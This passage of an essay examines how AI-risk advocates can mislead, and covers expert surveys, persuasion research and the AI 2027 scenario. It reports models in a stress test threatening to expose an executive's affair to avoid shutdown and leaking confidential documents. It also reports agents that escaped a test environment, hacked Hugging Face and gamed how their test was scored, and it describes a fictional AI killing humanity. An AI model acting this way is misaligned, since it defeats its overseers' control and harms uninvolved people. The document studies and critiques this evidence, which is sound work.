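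The post argues that the same pattern appears outside experiments. About 300 people marched through London in the largest protest yet held by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town drew more than 1,800 signatures. This comparison is weak evidence of which issue moves people more, because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching.

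Some people, including newcomers to the subject, do engage with the risk of extinction when speakers explain it at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. The respondents had all chosen to attend, so the results don't show how a random sample would react.

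Public opinion may also have changed since October 2025. In September 2026, a blunt warning from Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, spread further than earlier warnings. Fortune (2026) suggested that people were more willing to listen because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face, which made the idea of AI going rogue much less abstract.

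### When the advice misleads

Whether an advocate can follow Trippenbach and colleagues honestly depends partly on what the advocate believes. Suppose Nora thinks AI will cause serious unemployment and has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe. Victor is nearly sure of a catastrophe but thinks the worry about jobs is overblown. Both say in a speech, "AI could put millions of people out of work, so ask your representative to require independent safety audits." Victor is lying about jobs. If he instead says that most people are worried about their jobs, that may be true, but he misleads anyone who assumes he shares that worry.

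Nora believes what she says about jobs, and nobody has to list all their worries in every speech, but she misleads her audience if she lets them think that jobs are the reason she campaigns. The audits are also the wrong remedy for someone who signs her petition to protect their job. Shah warned that remedies for milder risks may do little against extinction, and the reverse may also be true. An AI system that passes every safety audit can still replace an accountant, perhaps more easily, since the employer will trust it.

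Trippenbach and colleagues avoid this difficulty with their main example, suicide linked to chatbots. They argue that public anger about these deaths could lead to testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. Testing and liability would plausibly make chatbots safer for teenagers, so a worried parent would get what they asked for. Messages about children did slightly worse than messages about jobs in the message test, but children are probably the more honest theme for a campaign about safety testing.

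Even a sincere advocate could mislead listeners by following the paper's advice on stories, though. The paper explains that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, so hearing about one teenager's death may lead them to believe such deaths are more common than they are. It then recommends stories of this kind, "regardless of how common they may be", as a way to make AI a political issue. An advocate who expects listeners to overestimate the danger and tells the story without correcting them breaks the rule of Bayesian honesty.

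*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* concedes much of Shah's objection. It says that campaigns on everyday harms could stall at age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans, which would calm the public without making governments any better at controlling dangerous systems. It suggests that campaigners can prevent this by linking each harm to wider reform, and offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The death of a teenager, Molly Russell, drew attention to what Instagram was showing children, and the law that followed covered far more than the original complaint. The post suggests that the same could happen with advanced AI but admits that this is unproven.

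The post also says, "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." Such alliances can be honest. One commenter thought the fear of extinction was massively overblown and refused to join a movement devoted to it, but would gladly join one that dealt with harms already visible. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* argues that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong, yet agrees with the AI safety movement that governments spend too little on preparing for pandemics and cyberattacks. People with these views would not be misled by an alliance with Nora, because they would know what she believes and would have decided to work with her on something else. A recruit who hears about extinction only after six months of campaigning for children has not had the chance to make that decision.

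### Whether people can worry about both

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they distract the public from harms AI is causing now. If so, Nora would have a decent reason to leave extinction out of a speech on jobs. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

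Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

One result, from the second experiment, did suggest distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so the earlier result may well have been due to chance, though a small effect is still possible.

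The experiments also measured only what individuals thought straight after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding or what regulators attend to. Newspapers have limited space, even if their readers can worry about two risks at once. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that talk of extinction could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down present harms. Nora can easily avoid presenting the risk that way.

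So Nora has little reason to fear that mentioning extinction will make her audience care less about jobs or children, but it might make them care less about what she says. Hoes and Gilardi did not test that, and none of their groups read about both kinds of risk together.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closer. In July and August 2026 the firm played messages about AI to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The approach that worked with all of them began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then turned to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are small, and a message that people like when they hear it may not change what they do afterwards. But a speech in that order would let Nora start with what her audience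 already cares about and still tell them what she fears most.

Some people have already connected the two worries on their own. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, describes a mother who read posts by AI insiders warning of human extinction as she walked home from dropping her children at school, and stopped abruptly in the street. In the message test, her children and the end of humanity would have been separate themes.

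## Overstating the evidence with expert surveys and alarming experiments

An advocate who speaks openly about extinction can still mislead people by overstating the evidence for that risk. This usually happens gradually, and everyone involved may be sincere. A researcher publishes a finding along with its limits, a speaker leaves out the limits to fit the finding on a slide, and other speakers copy the slide.

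### From a survey question to a slogan

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns about the effects of technology on society. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris recalls that in January 2023 they interviewed 100 leading people in AI and turned the results into a talk, "The AI Dilemma", which they gave in New York, Washington and San Francisco. On one slide, they said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance that humans will go extinct because of our inability to control AI.

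The talk compared this to boarding a plane, and Raskin repeated the comparison in a television interview with Lester Holt, which the forum post *Video Link* transcribes. Raskin said to imagine that half the engineers who built your plane think there is a 10 per cent chance it will crash and kill everyone, and Holt replied, "Leave me at the gate!"

The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied, a response rate of 17 per cent. To keep the survey short, it showed many questions only to a random subset of respondents. One of these asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The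 median of the 162 answers was 10 per cent, so at least half of the people who answered gave a probability of 10 per cent or more.

The slide presented these respondents as AI researchers in general. It left out disempowerment, which could mean that people survive but no longer control anything important. It also used the question wording that had produced the higher answer. When AI Impacts asked 149 other respondents about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, their median answer was 5 per cent.

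When asked more generally how likely the long-run effect of advanced AI was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", respondents again gave a median of 5 per cent. Of these respondents, 48 per cent gave at least 10 per cent and 25 per cent gave zero. A speaker who wanted to reassure people could have used the same survey to say that a quarter of AI researchers see no chance of disaster.

Sceptics can also mislead with the survey by saying that fewer than 4 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted answered the question behind the slide. This is true, but it sounds as if nearly everyone refused, when AI Impacts never showed the question to most of them. A random sample of 162 people is enough to estimate, to within about eight percentage points, what all 738 respondents would have said, but not what the 83 per cent who didn't reply would have said.

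The television report was more careful than the talk. According to *Video Link*, it said that nearly half of the researchers surveyed saw at least a 10 per cent chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". That matches the 48 per cent from the general question, which far more people had answered. Raskin then used the plane analogy, which replaced the "extremely bad outcome" with a crash that kills everyone.

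### What later surveys found

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2023, this time drawing on six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15 per cent. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

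| Survey and question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| 2022: extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022: the same, from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| 2023: "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| 2023: extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
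| 2023: the same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023: from AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| December 2024: the three extinction questions combined | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% |

The mean is often about three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. An advocate who says that researchers put the risk at 16 per cent and a sceptic who says 5 per cent may therefore both be describing the same 1,321 answers. Journalists sometimes confuse the mean with the median, as IFLScience did when it reported the 5 per cent median as a mean.

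In the table, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment is higher when the question specifies losing control of AI than when it covers AI in general. This is illogical, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause those outcomes. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the gap might be noise, or that people find a more specific story more believable. The same gap appeared in 2023 with several times as many answers, so noise now looks like the weaker explanation. If the wording can double the median, a speaker who quotes only one wording is affecting the figure the audience hears.

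The slogan has become more accurate since early 2023, when the evidence for the slide's version was one question with 162 answers. In the fourth survey, 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. It is now correct to say that about half of the researchers surveyed see at least a one in ten chance of extinction or something comparably bad.

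### Whether worried researchers replied more often

All these figures come from people who chose to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected criticism of the 2023 survey from several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many of them seemed to come from people who already expected doom. Some questions asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, and he thought almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received money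 from organisations linked to effective altruism.

Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to the general question but not to the wording of the three extinction questions. The assumption also doesn't seem to have inflated the answers, since the general question had the lowest mean of the four in 2023. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because a respondent who writes "10 per cent" without a mechanism in mind has reported a feeling about the subject more than an assessment of it.

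Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, ignored her invitation to take the survey because she doesn't generally respond to emails from strangers asking for more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people and people keen to be heard. If people who are keen to be heard are also more worried, the results exaggerate how worried the field is.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few sceptics could have quit partway through. People who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of superhuman machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5 per cent. Grace accepts that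 AI safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, but only about 10 per cent of respondents reported a particular interest in the subject.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that committed campaigners swamped the survey. But if people who have barely considered the question give the same median as their colleagues, the number may owe little to expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. About 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew little more than the name. This is the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running, and it is a central step in the argument for AI risk. In the same survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that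 such risks are generally overstated, so a campaigner on either side could find a figure to quote.

Selection may also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many optimists about what AI can achieve. Portfolio reports that the fourth survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

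Nobody knows how large the bias is, but we can calculate its effect under different assumptions. If researchers who see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the half of respondents who hold this view would represent a third of all researchers. If they were three times as likely to reply, they would represent a quarter. Either figure would make a much less impressive slogan, but concern would still be common in the field.

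### What the plane adds

The comparison with a plane encourages people to treat a survey of opinions like an inspection report. Planes almost never crash, and engineers know the record, so an engineer who puts the chance of a crash at one in ten has presumably found something wrong. Nobody has a record of what happens after people build machines more capable than themselves. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which used a similar analogy about Boeing, explains that inside an AI laboratory a 10 per cent estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

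Such estimates can also be unstable. Grace and colleagues cite research by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI to be nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as the roughly 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents meant anything so small, since a person who thinks the risk is one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. That seems right, but an aircraft engineer who had found a cracked wing would hardly change their estimate of the risk a millionfold after hearing about lightning.

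The analogy also treats the people surveyed as the plane's builders, which most of them weren't. They had published a paper at one of several large conferences, and they were guessing about systems that didn't yet exist. The questions mostly set no time limit, whereas a passenger wants to know about today's flight. The analogy also leaves out what the passengers might gain. In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of them still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of something as bad as extinction. In one respect, the analogy understates the danger, because a passenger can refuse to board but nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe.

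The strongest defence of the analogy is that uncertainty alone is enough to ground a plane. In the fourth survey, a quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes from this spread that the field can't agree on anything. If aircraft engineers disagreed that much, no airline would fly the plane, but that is because airlines have to show that a plane is safe before they sell tickets. The audience needs to decide whether AI companies should have to do the same, and a speaker who uses the analogy assumes that they should.

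AI Impacts claims much less for its results. The surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, though people have often said that none do. This would hold even if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply. Nora could put it this way: "In a survey from late 2024, about half the AI researchers who answered saw at least a one in ten chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and their answers are guesses." The argument from expert opinion may or may not persuade the public, but nobody who looked up the survey afterwards would feel misled.

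Single words can also mislead in summaries of expert opinion. Pillay (2024), writing in TIME, said that AI researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise safety research, but 70 per cent of those asked had said that it should have more priority than it does. The word "catastrophic" is even easier to misread. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged that, if nothing changed, 18 of them each had a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, an amount that one severe hurricane can cause. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* repeated these thresholds, but merged the separate estimates into a single 10 per cent chance and placed it just after Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 per cent chance that AI kills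 everyone. A hurried reader could easily think that the study confirmed Hinton's estimate.

### The blackmail experiment

Laboratory experiments seem to offer firmer evidence than opinions because they record what a system did. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers. To see how each model would act, they gave it control of an email account at an invented company and a goal such as promoting American industry. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

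Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. In the version most people quote, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In an adapted version of the scenario, the rate was 12 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and 1 per cent for its o4-mini.

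The researchers also varied the scenario to see what mattered. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even though their goals didn't conflict with the company's. In a different scenario, about corporate espionage, some leaked confidential documents when their goals did conflict with the company's, even though nobody threatened to replace them. When the researchers removed both pressures, the harmful behaviour almost disappeared. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in about 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that the situation seemed to be a test. This is evidence against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, although what a model writes about its situation may not be a reliable guide to how it produces its answers.

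The researchers acknowledged that they had deliberately closed off the gentler options, so that a model had to choose between failing at its goal and doing harm. They also noted that putting the affair and the shutdown close together in a short set of emails may have made blackmail an unusually obvious next move. They said they knew of no case in which a model had behaved like this in real use.

Retellings usually omit these limits. A published summary of The Diary Of CEO's *AI Expert* (2025), a November episode with Tristan Harris, says that leading models "exhibit uncontrollable, self-preserving behaviors like blackmailing humans". The present tense makes it sound as if chatbots are blackmailing their users now. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* more carefully says that models "in the lab" can learn to seek power and have tried to avoid shutdown, for instance by copying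 themselves to another server. But it doesn't say what the researchers did to produce this behavior, which readers need to know to judge how likely it is outside the lab.

Quoting a percentage makes the problem worse. "Claude blackmailed people 96 per cent of the time" is accurate only for one model given one invented inbox. People who aren't told about that setup will take 96 per cent as a measure of how dangerous the model is, but slightly different emails could have produced a very different rate, even zero.

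### The lesson of the chimpanzee

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticised this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. Many of them worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and they took the subject seriously. They compared studies of "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that a chimpanzee named Nim was combining signs into something like sentences. When he reviewed the videotapes, he concluded that Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers or responding to their prompts.

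Summerfield and colleagues thought that research on scheming risked repeating the mistakes of the ape researchers. Those researchers had been too ready to see human traits in their animals, had relied heavily on striking anecdotes and descriptions of behaviour, and had never worked out a strong theory of what they were looking for. Summerfield's team called for better experiments and more caution in describing the results, but didn't claim that AI systems could never scheme.

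This criticism only partly applies to the blackmail study. Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario many times and included versions without the threat or the conflict, so their evidence is better than an anecdote. They also described their work as a stress test, which only has to show that a failure can occur. Crash tests are useful to car makers even though they don't show how often drivers crash. And if a model ever sends a real executive a threatening email, the threat could do harm whether or not the model has anything like a human motive.

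The criticism still applies to what people conclude from the study. A model might have written the threat because its training had made it avoid shutdown in general. It might have been pursuing the goal in its instructions, which it could not do once it was switched off. Or it might have continued the story as such stories usually go, since an affair mentioned early tends to matter later. The first explanation suggests trouble in many settings, while the third suggests that the behaviour would become rarer in a long inbox of mostly mundane email. We cannot tell from a blackmail rate which explanation is right, but calling the model "self-preserving" assumes the first.

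Listeners should also know that the researchers chose the test, as the prosecutor did in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. In September 2026, one of the paper's authors, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, as Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports. People who expect danger are the most likely to look for it, and someone needs to look. The paper explains how the researchers built the scenario, so readers can allow for this, but a speaker who quotes only the 96 per cent gives listeners no way to do the same.

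### Criti-hype

Some critics think that alarming stories about AI help the people who sell it. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Critics who do this accept a company's claim that its product will transform the world, but predict terrible results instead of wonderful ones. They don't examine the company's least proven claim, that the product is immensely powerful, and duller problems that already exist get less attention.

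In September 2026, according to a *Bloomberg* account on Insider.gr, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might begin the era of artificial general intelligence. Within days, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the leading companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Brockman and Coxon drew opposite conclusions, but both would have given a listener the impression that AI was about to become extraordinary.

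People often simplify Vinsel's charge to the claim that the warnings are marketing. Coxon denied this in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), writing that the warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, when marketing came up in a video about the risks, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious because an AI laboratory pays her. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* instead argues that people should listen when the companies themselves raise the alarm.

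A company's motives are a poor test because either reading of them is possible. Sincerity doesn't settle much either, since the critics Vinsel describes can be sincere. He asks whether they have checked the claim about power. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, similarly said in Scripps News that scientific claims must be possible to disprove. A claim about what a particular system did last July is easier to test than "AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within ten years", which is hard to test before the ten years are up.

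### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents, systems that take many steps on their own, were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a real company whose website developers use to share AI models.

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. In its August report, METR judged that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how their test was scored.

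Most people heard a more dramatic version. NDTV described "hundreds of OpenAI agents ganging up", escaping and attacking another AI firm. Hundreds of agents did cooperate, escape and attack, but "ganging up" suggests hostility, and the article presents the incident as evidence that the world is already moving towards catastrophe. Insider.gr says that hundreds of agents coordinated to reach the open internet, but this was a means to their goal. Readers who aren't told the motive that METR reported will probably assume one they know from films.

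The incident counts against the broadest version of the criti-hype charge. The agents broke into another company rather than threatening an imaginary executive, so the claim about their abilities no longer depended on a company's boasting. It is also hard to see the incident as good publicity. Senators from both parties questioned OpenAI about the breach, and an analyst quoted by Insider.gr thought safety was becoming a more direct constraint on developing the most advanced models. The investigators worked at OpenAI's invitation, which limited their independence, but their account was unflattering to OpenAI.

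Vinsel's warning still applies to the retelling. A story about machines that rebel against their makers implies that the agents have a will of their own, which METR's finding does not support. The incident also does not show that the agents wanted to keep running indefinitely or gain power over people, which a later step in the argument for extinction requires.

The incident does illustrate the first step of that argument well. Developers wanted to measure a skill, but the agents pursued the score in a way nobody intended and harmed an uninvolved company. This is specification gaming, the milder failure recommended as a starting point in the 2022 post, except that it happened outside the laboratory and at a much larger scale. Nora can therefore describe it accurately without weakening her case: "Hundreds of AI agents broke into another company, apparently to find out how their own test was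 being marked." This is less frightening than a rebellion, but understanding how the test was marked helps listeners see why the agents could do harm without ill will. Listeners who expect a rebellion may relax when they learn that the agents bore nobody any.

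## Vivid stories, detailed scenarios and fear

People tend to think an event is more likely if they can easily picture it. Machines rebelling against their makers are easier to picture than software agents trying to find out how their test is scored. A speaker can therefore make an audience more worried about AI by telling a story that contains no evidence.

### How a story raises belief

Hearing about one teenager's death can make such deaths seem common, and imagining an event can make it seem more likely even when there are no examples of it. Just before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Each group then thought the result it had imagined was more likely, though neither had learned anything new about the voters.

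Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students who tried to imagine having familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, came to think they were more likely to catch it. Those who tried to imagine an inflamed liver found it difficult and came to think they were less likely to catch it. Most people find an AI catastrophe hard to imagine too, so if Nora simply asks her audience to imagine one, they may fail and conclude that it can't happen. A story could correct that mistake, but it could also make them overestimate the risk.

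Adding detail to a story can also make it seem more likely when it must be less likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe an experiment with 115 professional forecasters at a conference in July 1982. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the average answer was 0.14 per cent. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations, and the average answer was 0.47 per cent.

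The second group's answer should have been lower, because a suspension could also happen without an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a cause. The same mistake may explain why the AI Impacts surveys produced a higher median when the question specified loss of control.

### Ten steps and many routes

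Suppose Nora tells a story in ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent. A listener who found every step likely may well think the ending is likely too.

The 11 per cent is the chance of this particular story, though, and other routes may lead to the same ending. If there were 20 mutually exclusive routes to a catastrophe, each with a 1 per cent chance, the chance of a catastrophe would be 20 per cent. Showing that one route is very unlikely therefore does little to weaken the general claim that a catastrophe could happen.

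The reply "this is only one way it could happen" works only if other routes exist and don't all depend on the same doubtful step. If every route requires somebody to build an AI that outperforms people at almost everything, and the chance of that is 5 per cent, then the chance of a catastrophe by these routes can't exceed 5 per cent, however many there are. So an advocate who gives this reply should be able to describe some of the other routes and say which steps they share.

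Sceptics can misuse the multiplication too, because anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People who list the steps often forget that later steps become more likely once the earlier ones have happened. If the first of Nora's ten steps has an 80 per cent chance, and each later step has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 50 per cent chance.

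### Whether vividness persuades

Experiments have often failed to show that vivid messages are more persuasive, though most people assume they are. In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the research and found that concrete language, photographs and video usually changed people's judgments no more than duller versions of the same information. The main exception was that one person's case often had more influence than statistics, but cases and statistics differ in more ways than vividness.

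Taylor, Thompson and others later found a possible reason the assumption survives. People thought vivid messages would persuade others, even when the messages had changed their own minds no more than dull ones. Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly (1993) found that vivid details could make a message less persuasive to people who weren't paying close attention, probably because the details distracted them from the argument.

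Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, suggest that stories do have an effect but that it depends on what researchers measure. Zebregs and colleagues (2015) combined 15 studies and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. If that holds for AI, a good story would get Nora more letters to representatives than figures would, but the people writing them would understand the danger less well. Freling and colleagues (2020) drew on 61 papers and found that statistics were generally more persuasive than anecdotes, except when people were emotionally involved, for instance because the threat was severe, as human extinction would be.

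One experiment tested this with AI by giving 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about a harm such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or an AI-designed chemical weapon. Some people read about a single victim, while others read statistics on the scale of the problem. Every story increased concern, but the stories about a victim increased it more, and readers rated them more vivid. The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was also the only one that described an imagined future, since the others came from news reports.

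The researchers advised people who want to raise concern to make the risks vivid, but took no position on whether raising concern was good. One reader replied that concern can be a reasonable thing to measure if you are sure people have understood something true, but is otherwise a bad target. That seems right, because the experiment didn't show whether readers had learned how likely any of these harms were.

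Campaigners can also make AI sound frightening more subtly, by describing it in human terms. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 815 people in the United States. Most of them read articles about either chatbots or recommender systems, in one of two versions. Where one version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame for harms, whether people might lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

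The combined results suggested that the human-like wording made little or no difference to all but one of the outcomes, and the remaining outcome was inconclusive. The researchers acknowledge that repeated exposure over years might still have an effect. But replacing every "wants" with "is optimised for" is unlikely to change how worried an audience is.

A fifth group of 97 people read articles that explicitly warned of severe dangers from AI, and some of their views changed considerably. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society and were less confident that safety testing could prevent harm. The evidence for the first change is stronger because the question about society was the same before and after. The questions about safety testing were different each time, which could explain some of the second change. The study also had no group that read nothing, and people who have just read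 three alarming articles can probably guess the answers a researcher expects.

The warnings made people more pessimistic about AI in general. The evidence didn't clearly show whether they also changed people's minds about losing control of AI, the danger Nora most wants them to understand.

### A scenario with dates on it

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes the next few years of AI development almost month by month. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, China steals one of its models, and by the end of 2027 the company has an AI far better than any person at every intellectual task. Researchers find signs that the AI is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. People keep control if the company slows down, but if it keeps racing, the AI builds a robot economy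 and kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons.

*AI 2027* states that its goal was "predictive accuracy" and that it depicts "one of many possible futures". The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and collected comments from more than 100 readers. They also wanted the scenario to persuade. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said a scenario feels "more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thinks contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

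Nobody on the team thought events would follow the story exactly. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, told Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that the probability of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small". He said that readers sometimes overestimated the team's confidence, though he thought most did not. The team wrote two endings partly to avoid giving that impression.

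Lifland explained why a realistic scenario has to include some unlikely events. If something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, an author who always writes down the likeliest outcome will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about 67 per cent. A scenario built only from each month's likeliest outcome would therefore be unrealistic, because too little would happen in it. This is a good defence of including surprises, but readers still can't tell which ones the authors expect.

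When *AI 2027* came out, the year in its title was close to the authors' *mode*, the single year they thought most likely. Their *medians*, the years by which they thought there was an even chance, were later, because they also thought it might take decades. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches the best human experts was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected a longer wait. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander suggested thinking of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The scenario has a footnote about the difference, but readers are more likely to miss it than the title. Lifland said that readers focused on the year more than the team had expected, though he thought many had been right to conclude that it could happen quickly.

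The ending is a more serious example, because it is the part people are most likely to remember. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of an AI with its own goals killing *all* humans below 50 per cent, and that many of the authors were close to 50 when they wrote the story. He thought keeping people alive would take very few of such an AI's resources. The authors were much more confident that people would already have lost control by then. If Lifland remembers correctly, they gave perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the specific goal the AI has in the story. A reader who comes away certain that AI will release a plague has mistaken a detail for the main point, which is that people lose control of AI.

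### What the detail made possible

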